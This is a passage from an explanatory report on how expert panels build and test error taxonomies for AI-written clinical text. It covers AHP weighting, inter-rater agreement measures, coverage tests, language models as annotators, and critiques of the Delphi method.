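Each weight is a geometric mean divided by the sum of all the geometric means. Software usually calculates the weights from the table's principal eigenvector, which gives the same result for three items. The organisers can combine a panel's answers by taking the geometric mean of the answers in each cell, as in *Caregiver and Clinician Priorities for User-Centered Metaverse-Based Speech–Language Therapy*.

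The method includes a check for contradictions. With *n* items and a largest eigenvalue of λ, the consistency ratio is

CR = (λ − *n*) / ((*n* − 1) × *RI*)

where *RI* is the average value of (λ − *n*) / (*n* − 1) for random answers, about 0.58 for three items. The answers above fit together perfectly (2 × 3 = 6), so the ratio is 0. If the panellist had said 2 instead of 6 for the first and last items, it would be 0.12. The usual limit is 0.10, although *Measuring patients’ priorities using the Analytic Hierarchy Process* reports that some researchers accept 0.20.

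A low ratio does not mean that panellists agree. If a second panellist gave the opposite of every answer, both would have a ratio of 0, and combining their answers would give each error a weight of one-third. Equal weights can therefore mean either that panellists find all the errors equally important or that their opposing views cancel out.

The method is also a poor fit for severity grades because its scale stops at 9. Suppose a panellist thinks a major error is five times as bad as a minor one, and a critical error five times as bad as a major one. She can't say a critical error is 25 times as bad as a minor one. If she answers 9, the weights come out at about 1, 3.6 and 12.7 instead of 1, 5 and 25.

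In *Developing a Service Quality Index System for AI Health Care Chatbots*, Gu and Wang (2026) used the method to weight quality criteria, not error categories. Twenty experts from Chinese hospitals, universities and health commissions chose 17 criteria in five groups over two Delphi rounds, then compared the criteria in pairs. This project is separate from the health chatbot index whose panel rated 44 indicators.

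| Group | Roughly what it covers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | Relevant, understandable answers | 0.239 |
| Reliability | Trustworthy advice, risk warnings, privacy | 0.237 |
| Human-likeness | Personal and emotional attention | 0.187 |
| Tangibility | Layout, speech recognition, stable service | 0.170 |
| Responsiveness | Availability and speed | 0.167 |

If the five groups were weighted equally, each would have a weight of 0.200. Assurance, which Gu and Wang call the most important group, outweighs reliability by less than 1%. *Systematic assessment of benefits and risks*, a protocol for a study that uses the same method, treats a ratio of 1.1 as a significant difference. By that convention, assurance and reliability are tied, and so are tangibility and responsiveness. The weights mainly show that the panel as a whole valued assurance and reliability more than the other three groups.

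Even that difference hardly affects a chatbot's score. If a chatbot scores 80 out of 100 for assurance and reliability, 70 for human-likeness and 60 for the rest, its total is 71.4 with the panel's weights and 70 with equal ones. Similarly, *Putting Youth on the Map*, a study of young people's well-being, cites a Canadian index whose expert-weighted and equally weighted scores had a correlation of 0.96.

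The weights of individual criteria are even harder to interpret. A kind name, image and voice received 0.060, more than protecting privacy (0.051) or warning users about the limits of the answers (0.050). The experts may not have intended this ranking, because human-likeness splits its weight among three criteria and reliability among four, so each reliability criterion starts with a smaller share. The published weights also contain a mistake: the three criteria under responsiveness add up to 0.127 instead of 0.167. The missing 0.040 is twice the difference between the weights of human-likeness and responsiveness.

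A panel that wants weights should first check whether the weights would change any decision. *Construction of a comprehensive value assessment framework for renal denervation therapy* includes a one-way sensitivity analysis, which varies one weight at a time to see how much the results depend on it. If no plausible change in the weights would alter which system a hospital chooses, equal weights are simpler and spare the panel a tedious questionnaire.

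### Can a language model grade severity?

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, compared 25 university students with four models (GPT-4o, Doubao, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1). They took Chinese descriptions of pictures of people and changed one written character in each, so that it gave the wrong gender, age, clothing colour or type of clothing. Students and models rated each faulty description from 0 to 100, with lower ratings for more severe errors. They compared it with either a correct description or the picture, which only GPT-4o and Doubao could process.

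| Judge | Order of errors, most severe first |
|---|---|
| Students | Gender, colour, age, clothing type |
| Doubao | The same, apart from a negligible difference when it saw the pictures |
| GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | Gender, age, colour, clothing type |

The students rated colour errors about 16 points lower than age errors, whereas GPT-4o rated them about 2 points higher. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models lack the neural mechanisms people use to process colour, but the experiment did not test that explanation. Doubao ranked the error types in the right order but separated them less clearly than the students did.

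People don't always rank errors in the same order either. An earlier study from 2020, with online participants, found colour errors the most severe, followed by errors in gender, clothing type and age. Its method differed slightly, which may explain the different ranking.

The experiment is weak evidence about clinical errors because its participants rated the general quality of a description, without a written severity scale and with no patient who could come to harm. Current models are also far more capable than those from 2025. But the experiment shows how a summary statistic can hide a specific weakness. DeepSeek-V3's ratings correlated at 0.78 with the students' when both worked from text alone, although the model was too lenient about colour. A hospital that wants a model to grade errors in discharge summaries should therefore compare the model's grades with clinicians' grades separately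 for each category of error, because a model that grades wrong doses correctly could still treat every failure to mention a nodule as minor.

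## Testing whether reviewers can apply the agreed categories

After three rounds of argument, the panellists know what their definitions mean, but the reviewers who will use the taxonomy have only the written definitions. The steering group therefore has to test whether reviewers can apply the categories using those definitions alone.

A written codebook is often not enough for new reviewers to apply the categories consistently. *When F1 Is Not Enough* describes a codebook for sorting statements about European summits by whether the speaker claims credit, shares it or shifts blame. Coders who had trained together over several rounds reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, while independent coders with only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The first group had probably settled many cases in conversation without writing the answers down.

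### Turning the list into a codebook

The codebook contains the entries for all categories and the general rules the steering group settled while drafting, such as how much text gets one label. It also needs rules for handling conflicts between documents in the record and for deciding which discrepancies are small enough to ignore.

For a pilot, the steering group might take 60 real summaries, including some for patients with several illnesses, and set half aside. Two reviewers from outside the panel would label the first 30 independently. The steering group would then compare their labels, revise the codebook and give the same reviewers the other 30. Reusing the first 30 would be a weak test of the revisions, because the reviewers would remember the answers. A stricter test would give the last 30 to two new reviewers who took no part in the discussions.

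### Kappa and alpha

Suppose the steering group has already marked 100 errors and asks two annotators to sort each one into one of two categories.

| | B: omission | B: wrong detail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: omission | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| A: wrong detail | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 80 errors, but some of that is luck. Each annotator chose "omission" 70% of the time. If they had handed out labels at random in those proportions, they would both have chosen "omission" for 49% of the errors (0.7 × 0.7) and "wrong detail" for 9% (0.3 × 0.3), which makes 58% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got beyond that, as a share of how far they could have got:

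κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha pools all 200 labels to find the expected disagreement. Of these, 140 are "omission" and 60 are "wrong detail", so two labels drawn at random from the pool differ with a probability of 2 × 140 × 60 / (200 × 199), or 0.422. The annotators disagreed on 20% of the errors, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.422, or 0.53. The two measures are nearly equal here, but alpha also works with more than two annotators and with missing labels. It suits severity grades because it can give more weight to a disagreement between "minor" and "critical" than to one between "minor" and "major".

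Both measures drop sharply when one category is rare. If the annotators had agreed on 78 omissions and only 2 wrong details, with the same 20 disagreements, they would still have agreed 80% of the time, but kappa would have been 0.05. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, had two AI models review 5,898 possible errors in notes by AI scribes, programs that write up consultations for doctors. The models agreed on 86.2% of the possible errors, but kappa was only 0.44 because both models rejected most of them. It's best to publish the whole table so readers can see why a figure is low. The usual minimum for alpha, 0.667, is a convention, like the 75% threshold for panel votes.

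In the worked example, someone had already found the errors. In real use, annotators have to find them as well, and agreement is then much lower. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* counts two people as agreeing if their marks overlap and carry the same category:

| Category | Agreement between people (F1) |
|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 0.37 |
| Omission | 0.36 |
| Addition | 0.26 |
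| Awkward | 0.19 |
| Inappropriate for context | 0.07 |
| Other | 0.02 |

Agreement tended to be lower for rare categories, though rarity doesn't fully explain the differences. Annotators used "awkward" more often than "omission" but agreed on it about half as well, perhaps because awkwardness is a matter of taste.

### Which definitions go back to the panel

An overall figure doesn't show what to fix. For that, the steering group needs a table of confusions, which sets one annotator's labels against the other's. In this invented pilot, two annotators have labelled 100 errors in discharge summaries:

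| | B: omitted follow-up finding | B: wrong follow-up detail | B: wrong medication detail | B: unsupported addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: omitted follow-up finding | 20 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| A: wrong follow-up detail | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| A: wrong medication detail | 0 | 0 | 26 | 1 |
| A: unsupported addition | 0 | 0 | 7 | 19 |

Reviewers A and B agreed on 74 of the 100 errors, with a kappa of 0.65. In 17 of the 26 disagreements, they chose different follow-up categories, and each of the two categories was sometimes A's choice and sometimes B's. In another seven, A chose "unsupported addition" and B chose "wrong medication detail".

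The steering group then reads some of the affected summaries against the codebook, as it did with the draft. The procedure in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, slightly adapted for two human annotators, leads to one of three steps:

| What the steering group finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| The codebook clearly supports one of the labels | Explains the rule to the annotator who missed it |
| The wording is unclear, but the panel's intention is plain | Rewords the entry and tests it on new summaries |
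| The case needs a rule that the panel never considered | Sends the definition back to the panel |

Suppose the seven one-way cases are all wrong doses. The definition of "unsupported addition" excludes details that the record gives differently, so annotator A misread the codebook. Most of the 17 are less clear. In the record, for example, a CT scan is due in three months, but the summary has only "CT chest advised". The annotators disagree about whether this is missing information or a faulty detail. The codebook covers wrong dates but not missing ones, and nobody has asked the panel whether a missing date is an error. That question should go to the panel, along with several of the real passages.

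The panel could also merge the two follow-up categories. Kappa would rise to 0.86, but the counts would no longer distinguish a forgotten nodule from a wrong clinic date. A rise in agreement after a merger isn't evidence of a better taxonomy, because annotators would always agree on the label if the only category were "error". Rewording won't help if annotators disagree about what good care requires, as two of the three psychiatrists did over disclaimers.

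Catch-all categories can be hard to apply, so the steering group should read everything that annotators put in them. For *CaseReportBench* (2025), two medical experts sorted details from case reports. They agreed on more than 90% of the entries for pregnancy and for skin, but disagreed substantially about "none". In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, a language model applied a codebook of twelve kinds of political violence and did worst on "other".

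### PDSQI-9, a rating instrument with a fuller set of tests

PDSQI-9 is probably the most thoroughly tested instrument that an expert panel has developed for evaluating AI-written clinical text. Physicians use it to rate summaries of a patient's earlier notes on nine attributes, such as accurate, thorough and succinct. These attributes are quality criteria, not error categories.

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes a three-round "semi-Delphi" process in which nine people developed the instrument. Three were physicians, and the others worked in software, data science, quality improvement and computational linguistics. They started from an older instrument for notes that physicians write, dropped two attributes, and added attributes for citations and stigmatising language. Then they wrote definitions and scales and piloted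 them until every tester agreed on the wording. The article mentions no anonymous votes or consensus threshold. The three physicians on the panel were also the ones who tried the draft, so the pilot was not an outside test. The same physicians later trained the raters.

Seven other physicians rated the summaries after a live training session and practice cases. The developers had GPT-4o and two smaller models write the summaries, often with instructions to make mistakes, so that quality would vary. The developers report 779 summaries, but this must be the number of ratings, since the models wrote only 200.

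| Test | Result | What it adds to the panel's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of five raters' average (ICC) | 0.867 | Five trained physicians together rank summaries consistently |
| Agreement between individual raters (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.575 | One physician's score is much less dependable |
| Factor analysis, which looks for attributes that rise and fall together | Four factors, covering 58% of the variance | Accuracy, clarity and thoroughness vary largely on their own |
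| Best summaries against worst | p < 0.001 | Scores fall when a summary is bad on purpose |
| Correlation with the length of the original notes | −0.31 for "thorough" | Scores drop where the task is harder, as one would expect |

The first two results are compatible. If the average of five raters' scores has a reliability of 0.867, the formula for the reliability of an average gives about 0.57 for a single rater. The article stresses the higher figure, but a hospital where one physician checks each summary should use the lower one.

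Agreement also varied widely between attributes. Alpha was 0.77 for citations, which a rater can see on the page, and 0.39 for accuracy, the attribute closest to an error count. It was only 0.15 for comprehensibility, partly because nearly all the summaries were easy to read, which left few differences between them for raters to agree on.

The developers report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.879 as proof that the attributes belong together, but this figure is probably another measure of agreement between raters. They also report an alpha for each attribute separately, although alpha measures consistency among several items and a single attribute is only one item. For seven of the eight attributes, alpha equals the ICC exactly, as it would if the calculation treated the raters as the items. Based on the eigenvalues in the article's appendix, alpha for consistency among the attributes could be at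 most about 0.71.

Of the four factors, one consists almost entirely of "comprehensible", another of "accurate", and a third mainly of "thorough". This is a good reason not to add the nine scores into a total, because high scores for clarity and tidiness could offset a low score for accuracy. The comparison of best and worst was also an easy test, because it compared GPT-4o, given clean instructions, with small models told to make errors. No test measured whether patients with low-scoring summaries came to harm.

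### Errors that fit no category

Annotators can agree perfectly when applying a list of categories that omits a common error. Coverage therefore needs a separate test, in which people collect errors without using the list and then try to assign each one to a category on it.

Hose, Handley and colleagues applied the classification from *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI* to a chatbot and an AI scribe. They found 45 errors in the chatbot's answers to 27 medical questions, 42% of them omissions, and 66 errors in the scribe's notes on 11 visits, 83% of them omissions. A quarter of the chatbot's errors and none of the scribe's were of high clinical significance.

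*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) gives the four categories for faulty output and reports results for two scribes. Product A also made 66 errors on 11 scripted visits, 83% of them omissions, so the two publications seem to share these data and shouldn't count as separate tests.

| Category | Roughly what it covers | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|---|
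| Omission | Key information is missing | 55 | 33 |
| Addition | Inappropriate or irrelevant information | 3 | 7 |
| Wrong output | An incorrect statement | 4 | 6 |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | Correct, but unsuitable in the clinical context | 4 | 15 |

Every error fit a category, as expected with categories this broad, but irrelevant information fits two. If a scribe adds a true but useless fact to a note, one reviewer could classify it as an addition and another as irrelevant text. Two reviewers categorised the errors independently and then discussed their differences, but Biro and colleagues report no measure of agreement before the discussion. Readers therefore can't tell how much product B's count of 15 irrelevant passages depends on how the reviewers separated the two categories.

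Fox and colleagues used the same four headings, divided into 13 finer categories, for a much larger count of errors. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times for errors. Two models then tried to refute each important candidate, and a third decided when they disagreed. The 618 findings that survived correspond to about 265 distinct errors, because several searches often found the same one. Software grouped most of the findings into 17 clusters, and a language model placed each cluster in the scheme.

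It could place 16 of them. In the consultation behind the last cluster, a clinician proposed a thumb spica (a kind of splint), then immediately changed their mind and chose a wrist brace instead. Notes from two of the products record the spica as applied, treating an abandoned idea as the final decision. The scribes hadn't invented the device, since the clinician had mentioned it, nor had they turned a denial into a report.

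This is weak evidence of a gap in the published taxonomies, because all 11 findings come from that one consultation and amount to about two distinct errors, and no person checked the model's decision that no existing category fitted. A reviewer could reasonably have filed them under "wrong output", but a developer couldn't tell from that heading that the problem to fix is the scribe ignoring corrections. A steering group should therefore test coverage at the level of detail it plans to use when counting errors. One such case doesn't justify a new category, but it would be a useful example of a tricky case in the codebook.

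Another 41 findings (6.6%) have no top-level heading. This is weak evidence about the scheme, because the program that sorted the findings matched keywords and found none in these descriptions.

A coverage test can also find nothing missing from the list. For *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), two clinical experts labelled 360 cases in which groups of AI models had discussed medical questions and found no kind of failure outside the list. If those cases were a fair sample, unlisted failures probably affect fewer than 1% of cases. However, people given a list may look mainly for what is on it, so reviewers should first search without the list, as the ten NASA scientists did.

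### Errors that nobody marks

A good list of error categories doesn't help if reviewers overlook the errors. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers first judged each section of an answer, usually a paragraph or a list item, and GPT-5 searched the same sections for errors. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers then separately reviewed 834 sections. In nearly all of these, the first annotators had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5.

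| | Share of errors found, by the medical experts' verdicts | By the fact-checkers' verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| One first-pass annotator | 21% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 80% |

The annotators agreed 85% of the time, but mostly that nothing was wrong. Their alpha was about 0.15, and they unanimously marked an error in only six of 1,741 sections. Percentage agreement alone might have suggested that the annotation had gone well.

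These figures probably exaggerate the gap between people and GPT-5. The reference contains only errors that had already been flagged, and GPT-5 supplied many of the candidates. Reviewers also saw the comments attached to each flag, so persuasive but wrong comments may have misled them. New runs of GPT-5, whose flags nobody had reviewed, did worse but still found far more errors than a single annotator did.

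Different rules also explain some of the missed errors. The first annotators were told not to verify references, and their error labels didn't cover missing information. The later reviewers could count both kinds of error. A clearer codebook might close part of the gap, although the experts judged many of the missed errors to be major.

Reviewers still disagreed in the second review. Two medical experts judging the same section agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. Cecil and Freedman then tried their method on MedExpert, an existing dataset with error labels from specialists. Medical experts found an error in 78% of the sections that GPT-5 flagged but the original labels treated as correct. Some of these errors were outside the intended scope of MedExpert's labels.

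If each reviewer independently finds 20% of the errors, two would find 36% between them, and five would find 67%. The real figures would be lower because subtle errors are hard for everyone to find. Asgari and colleagues had two doctors review each note, so the error rates they reported may be too low.

Missed errors can also distort the mix of categories. Biro and colleagues point out that a clinician can recognise a wrong statement on the page but has to remember the visit to notice an omission. A pilot should therefore pool the errors found by several reviewers, have someone else confirm them, and report the share of each category that a single reviewer found. Planting known errors in the summaries, including omissions, would give a second estimate of that share.

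### Language models as annotators

Few hospitals can pay five people to read every summary, so many will want a language model to apply the taxonomy. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs as Span Annotators* that models agreed only moderately with skilled annotators on three tasks, including marking translation errors. The models made mistakes about as often as skilled crowdworkers and cost much less.

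A model may find an error and still give it the wrong label. In *Beyond Scalar Scores*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 400 pairs of radiology reports. The second report in each pair contained either a clinically significant error or a harmless change, and each change belonged to one of 12 categories. The models tended to sort the changes into a few broad categories, such as description, location and severity, and seldom used narrow ones such as uncertainty or terminology. When the models marked the changes first and graded them in a second step, GPT-5.1 chose "description" 113 times and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it 96 times, although it was the correct category for only 60 pairs.

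A hospital that relied on such labels might conclude that its system describes findings badly, when the real problem is that it turns "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia". The mislabeling may come partly from the categories, since many changes to a report could pass as changes of description. The study compared the models' labels only with each change's intended category, so it can't show whether radiologists would have sorted the changes better. The models are also about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

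The same models often treated harmless rewording as a serious error. When they marked and graded in one step, GPT-5.1 caught 98.5% of the significant errors but accepted only 42.5% of the harmless changes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 91.5% and accepted 84.0%. Splitting the task into two steps raised GPT-5.1's acceptance of harmless changes to 69.5% but lowered Claude's to 51.0%.

Models seem to agree more when the wording makes the error obvious. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), AI judges assessed whether a risk was present in a medical answer. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.70 for statements about doses, 0.27 for overconfident claims and 0.19 for high-alert medication. A list of high-alert drugs might improve agreement on the last category. Explicit rules can work. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, a seven-category codebook with rules for ambiguous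 cases gave a kappa of at least 0.57 between the human experts' labels and those of each of two models.

Using models as reviewers also causes practical problems. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, at least 80% of the positions models gave for their marks didn't match the words they quoted, so the researchers had to search for the words. In *Real-World Summarization*, models marked more errors when they were told to be more lenient and given an example of a correct mark.

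Changing a model's instructions can matter more than changing the model. Fox and colleagues had the same model review the same 1,295 candidate errors twice. It upheld 9.3% when instructed to refute whatever it defensibly could, and 79.0% when instructed to judge what a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. For text under the wrong heading, the strict panel of models upheld 4.3% and the lenient reviewer 88.5%, so the standard affects which kinds of errors are upheld as well as how many. The steering group should treat the prompt as part of the codebook and publish it. Whenever the prompt or the model changes, the group should repeat the pilot and produce a separate table of confusions against human labels.

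## How to judge a taxonomy that rests on expert consensus

Most hospitals that use an error taxonomy will have had no part in building it. They trust it because a panel of experts agreed on it, and that trust depends on four premises:

1. The panel knows which errors matter.
2. The process finds out what panellists agree on and doesn't manufacture the agreement.
3. Reviewers apply the agreed definitions consistently.
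4. The errors that reviewers mark track harm to readers.

Researchers have argued over the first two since the 1970s. The last two lie outside anything a vote can show.

### Does the panel know which errors matter?

A pharmacist immediately sees that apixaban once daily is half the dose. A family doctor who has had to call a hospital for a missing scan result knows which omissions cause trouble. Someone without this kind of experience would probably judge Mrs A's summary correct.

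The best-known attack on the value of expertise came from inside RAND, where the Delphi method began. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974) reviewed studies that had put the same questions to experts and laypeople, and concluded that their answers were often indistinguishable. In one of these studies, 25 housewives and 26 experts gave nearly the same forecasts about communication services in the home. *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978) describes a similar case. After 58 senior scientists and science administrators had judged how technology would change American values, another researcher put the same questions to 192 engineering students and later to 43 sociology students, and found no real differences.

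Similar answers don't show that either group was right. The housewives knew a good deal about homes, much as family doctors know a good deal about reading discharge summaries. Sackman also dismissed some evidence for expertise too quickly. In one set of economic forecasts, the more experienced group was more accurate 20 times, the less experienced group 10 times, and they tied twice. He called this marginal because it wasn't significant at the 5% level, but a lead that large in a small sample is hardly evidence that experience makes no difference.

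Expertise seems to help when it matches the question. Rowe and Wright describe a 1971 experiment in which staff of a computing company and naval personnel estimated facts over several rounds. Their accuracy rose on questions from their own field and fell on the others. OBrien also found one study in which experts clearly did better, writing higher-quality health plans than consumers did. The consumers' plans were more innovative, but the experts found them unacceptable. Clinicians might likewise find a category proposed by patients unacceptable.

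A team could test this premise with old summaries, some of which had led to reported incidents. It would hide the outcomes and ask both the panel and a group of newly qualified doctors which errors had caused the incidents. If the new doctors guessed as well as the panel did, the panel's seniority would add little.

### Does the process manufacture agreement?

Sackman's more serious charge was that Delphi produces "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". Panellists may assume the group's median is correct, and by the third or fourth round those who still disagree may give in so that no one has to complete another questionnaire.

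He compared this with an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, in which people in a dark room watched a point of light that seemed to drift but never moved. Their estimates of the movement differed at first, but after hearing one another's estimates they settled on a shared figure within a few rounds.

Sackman's other example is a 1938 study in which 246 people estimated the next year's membership of the US Communist Party. At first, the middle half of the answers ran from 100,000 to 1,000,000. The researcher then gave the same people past membership figures that were five times too high, and the middle half narrowed to between 160,000 and 180,000. A group can evidently agree closely on a wrong number. But the study is poor evidence of conformity, because these people were responding to false figures, not to pressure from one another.

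The comparison with Sherif's light also works poorly for definitions. Panellists who discuss a definition exchange reasons, and the wording changes between rounds. In the invented example, they agreed on "She improved on antibiotics" because the third definition finally explained what follows from a record. Sherif's subjects had nothing comparable to learn. But a reader who sees only the final percentage can't tell whether panellists understood the category better or got tired of disagreeing.

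Sackman concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and unvalidated, and that institutions should drop it until experiments had established its methods. He examined about 150 of several hundred studies and conceded that he had not proved most of their results unreliable.

The journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted a 1975 issue to replies to Sackman's critique of Delphi. OBrien quotes Olaf Helmer, one of Delphi's inventors, who called the critique a "singularly vituperative attack" based on misconception but accepted that many criticisms of the method were justified. Another commentator, Twiss, thought that Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support but that RAND's decision to publish them gave them some weight. OBrien concluded that the method's validity had still not been established after 25 years.

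The journal's senior editor, Harold Linstone, also co-edited a handbook of the method, *The Delphi Method*, that year. The handbook (Linstone and Turoff, 1975) defines Delphi as a way of structuring group communication and calls it "more of an art than a science". That definition avoids much of Sackman's criticism, since nobody expects a way of communicating to pass the tests for a measuring instrument. But if Delphi only organises a conversation, agreement at the end is weak evidence that the result is right.

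Two checks would help to separate real from manufactured agreement. Khodyakov and colleagues recommend running at least two randomly assigned panels and keeping what both accept, and the gap between the two panels in the RNA study supports this. An easier check is to send panellists the accepted definitions again six months later and have them vote privately, without seeing anyone else's votes. If support for a category has dropped sharply, the earlier agreement was probably partly due to pressure, though some people may have changed their minds.

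### What forecasting experiments can tell a taxonomy panel

Defenders of Delphi can point to a respectable record in forecasting and estimation. Rowe and Wright counted the studies that compared its accuracy with that of other ways to combine opinions:

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary group meetings | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| The average of people who never interact | 12 | 2 | 2 |

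These counts give a small difference the same weight as a large one, and some of the methods compared with Delphi may have been weak. Sackman objected to one widely cited comparison because the face-to-face groups had no leader and had to discuss each question for a fixed time, whether or not they had finished. Many experiments also used students and almanac questions. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, a 1999 review, suggests that a Delphi run to the ideal specification might do better than these laboratory versions.

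Feedback may not be the reason Delphi groups do well. Rowe and Wright cite experiments in which people who answered several times without feedback did as well as Delphi groups, or better. But most Delphi groups in such experiments saw only averages without arguments, so the result is weak evidence about panels that exchange reasons.

The bigger difficulty for an error taxonomy is that averaging opinions can improve a forecast but not a definition. When twenty people guess a number, the high guesses partly cancel out the low ones, so the average can be closer to the true value than most of the individual guesses. But if half the panel wants reviewers to count every omitted scan and the other half wants them to count only overdue ones, no average of the two rules is closer to the truth than either. A majority can choose one, but that shows only which rule was more popular.

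The results apply better to the factual questions that arise while building a taxonomy, such as how often a system invents tests or whether a family doctor would notice a wrong dose. The findings about social pressure probably apply too, and the pressure may even be stronger when there is no right answer to rely on, as in Sherif's light experiment.

The advice on how many rounds to run is less useful. In one experiment cited by Rowe and Wright, estimates improved until the fourth round, and in another accuracy peaked at the third. For a definition, agreement among panellists when they label new passages is a better sign that it is time to stop.

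Before the pilot, a steering group could ask each panellist to predict how many of ten outside reviewers will label a given passage "unsupported addition", then compare the predictions with the pilot's results. If the predictions are poor, the panellists don't know how other people read their definitions, even if they all agree with one another.

### Do the labels hold up in use?

Sackman judged Delphi against the American Psychological Association's standards for tests. By his account, psychologists let experts propose test questions but no longer accepted expert opinion as the only proof that a test worked. Experts are similarly well placed to propose categories for an error taxonomy, but the third and fourth premises need evidence from people using those categories.

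He also complained that Delphi organisers rarely drew up a taxonomy of their subject before choosing questions, so nobody could tell whether the questions covered the subject. A panel that is building a taxonomy can't draw one up first, so it has to test coverage afterwards.

Reviewers will probably label errors consistently when a codebook has written rules for awkward cases, as the form did for the clinicians who rated how chatbots handled suicide risk. But the three psychiatrists had written descriptions of every score and still applied different standards. A small pilot with outside reviewers can show within a few days whether a particular taxonomy produces consistent labels, so a team has little excuse for not running one.

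The link to harm is much harder to establish. Clinicians can correctly explain how half a dose of apixaban could lead to a stroke. But whether this happens to patients depends on how often a pharmacist queries the dose first, which panellists may not know.

To test whether patients are more likely to miss a follow-up scan when a summary leaves it out, researchers could compare old summaries that omitted a scan with similar ones that mentioned it, and check which patients had the scan. If 10% of patients missed it when the summary mentioned it and 20% when it didn't, researchers would need about 200 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to alert the doctors of anyone whose scan was still outstanding. Even a clear result could mislead, because patients with complicated records may have both more omissions in their summaries and more missed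 scans.

Researchers could avoid that problem by running a trial in which they give family doctors invented summaries, decide at random which ones contain an error, and record what each doctor would do next. This would measure decisions instead of injuries, but it could show that some errors in the taxonomy don't affect doctors' decisions and that others regularly lead to wrong ones.

### What CREDES, ACCORD and DCAT can detect

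Three tools help people to report or appraise consensus studies:

| Tool | Main users | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CREDES, from palliative care | Organisers of Delphi studies | How to run and report a study, including separate results for each round, changes to the items, limitations, and conclusions that fit the results |
| ACCORD | Authors of any consensus study in biomedicine | What to report, such as how the organisers chose the panel and defined consensus |
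| DCAT | Readers, and teams planning a study | Sixteen questions about design, conduct and analysis, leading to an overall rating |

The first two mainly help readers find information. *CREDES Criteria*, a completed form from one study, lists the pages where each topic appears. A reader can use it to find the discussion of limitations but must read that discussion to judge whether it is good. For ACCORD, Logullo and colleagues (2024) provide explanations and examples.

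DCAT goes further, because the appraiser has to judge the study. Grant and Khodyakov (2025) presented it in the BMJ paper *Proposal for a critical appraisal tool for studies using the Delphi method* as the first appraisal tool for Delphi studies. They drew on the literature and their own experience of running such studies. In the version in the RAND manual by Khodyakov and colleagues, the appraiser answers "yes", "no" or "unsure" to each question. Four core questions cover the four standard features of the Delphi method. The other 12 cover topics such as the choice of experts, dropout, pilot testing and ethics.

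The overall rating runs from high to critically low, and a "no" to any core question should lower it by at least one level. The IMPACT framework, whose panel voted only once, could therefore rate no better than moderate. Twelve of the 16 questions depend on the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", so two careful appraisers could easily reach different ratings.

The top rating means that a study "provides a reasonable representation of panelists' views". This is worth rating, but it covers the argument only up to the second premise. In the invented example, nearly all the panellists backed "unsupported addition" in the first round. If the steering group had simply repeated that vote with good feedback and kept everyone anonymous, the study could have earned the top rating even though its own panel applied the definition in conflicting ways.

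A taxonomy panel may do its work well and still fall short on DCAT. Under DCAT, at least two rounds should use the same rating protocol, with only minor changes to the questions. The panel may have to rewrite a definition completely between rounds, and a strict appraiser might not count that as repetition.

None of the three tools can detect a category that nobody thought of, a bias that all the panellists share, or a clerical mistake that leaves no trace in the article, such as sending panellists the wrong averages. The tools also don't apply to a taxonomy built without a formal consensus process, even one that outside users have tested on real text, like the scheme by Martin-Boyle and colleagues.

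### Questions for a published taxonomy

A reader therefore needs some questions from these tools and some that they leave out:

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Did the panel agree on error categories? | The items are properties such as "accuracy", with a rating scale |
| Who was on the panel, and who declined or dropped out? | The article describes the panellists only as "experts", or most work for the developer |
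| When did the organisers fix the rule for agreement? | The threshold first appears in the final article |
| What happened in each round? | Only the accepted items and their final percentages appear |
| Did panellists vote on the final wording and try it on real passages? | The steering group edited the definitions after the last vote |
| Could outsiders apply the codebook? | The only agreement figures come from the developers, or from reviewers who had already discussed their differences |
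| Did anyone look for errors without the list? | Reviewers had the list from the start, and every error fitted |
| What evidence connects the labels to harm? | "Validated" means only that experts approved of the items |
| Which AI systems wrote the sample texts, and when? | The article names no model or date |

The rule for agreement deserves particular attention because when Khodyakov and colleagues tried five common types of consensus measure, the results ranged from consensus on almost every question to consensus on none.

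A taxonomy with a warning sign may still be sound. An article may omit the results of each round to save space, and its authors may supply them on request. But if outsiders have never applied the codebook, a hospital should run its own pilot before comparing systems.

### When the text changes and the taxonomy doesn't

Khodyakov and colleagues advise organisers to publish the dates of each round, because events can change what experts think. In their example, experts' ratings of opioid policies shifted when the pandemic changed the rules on remote consultations. For panels on AI-generated text, the text itself also changes.

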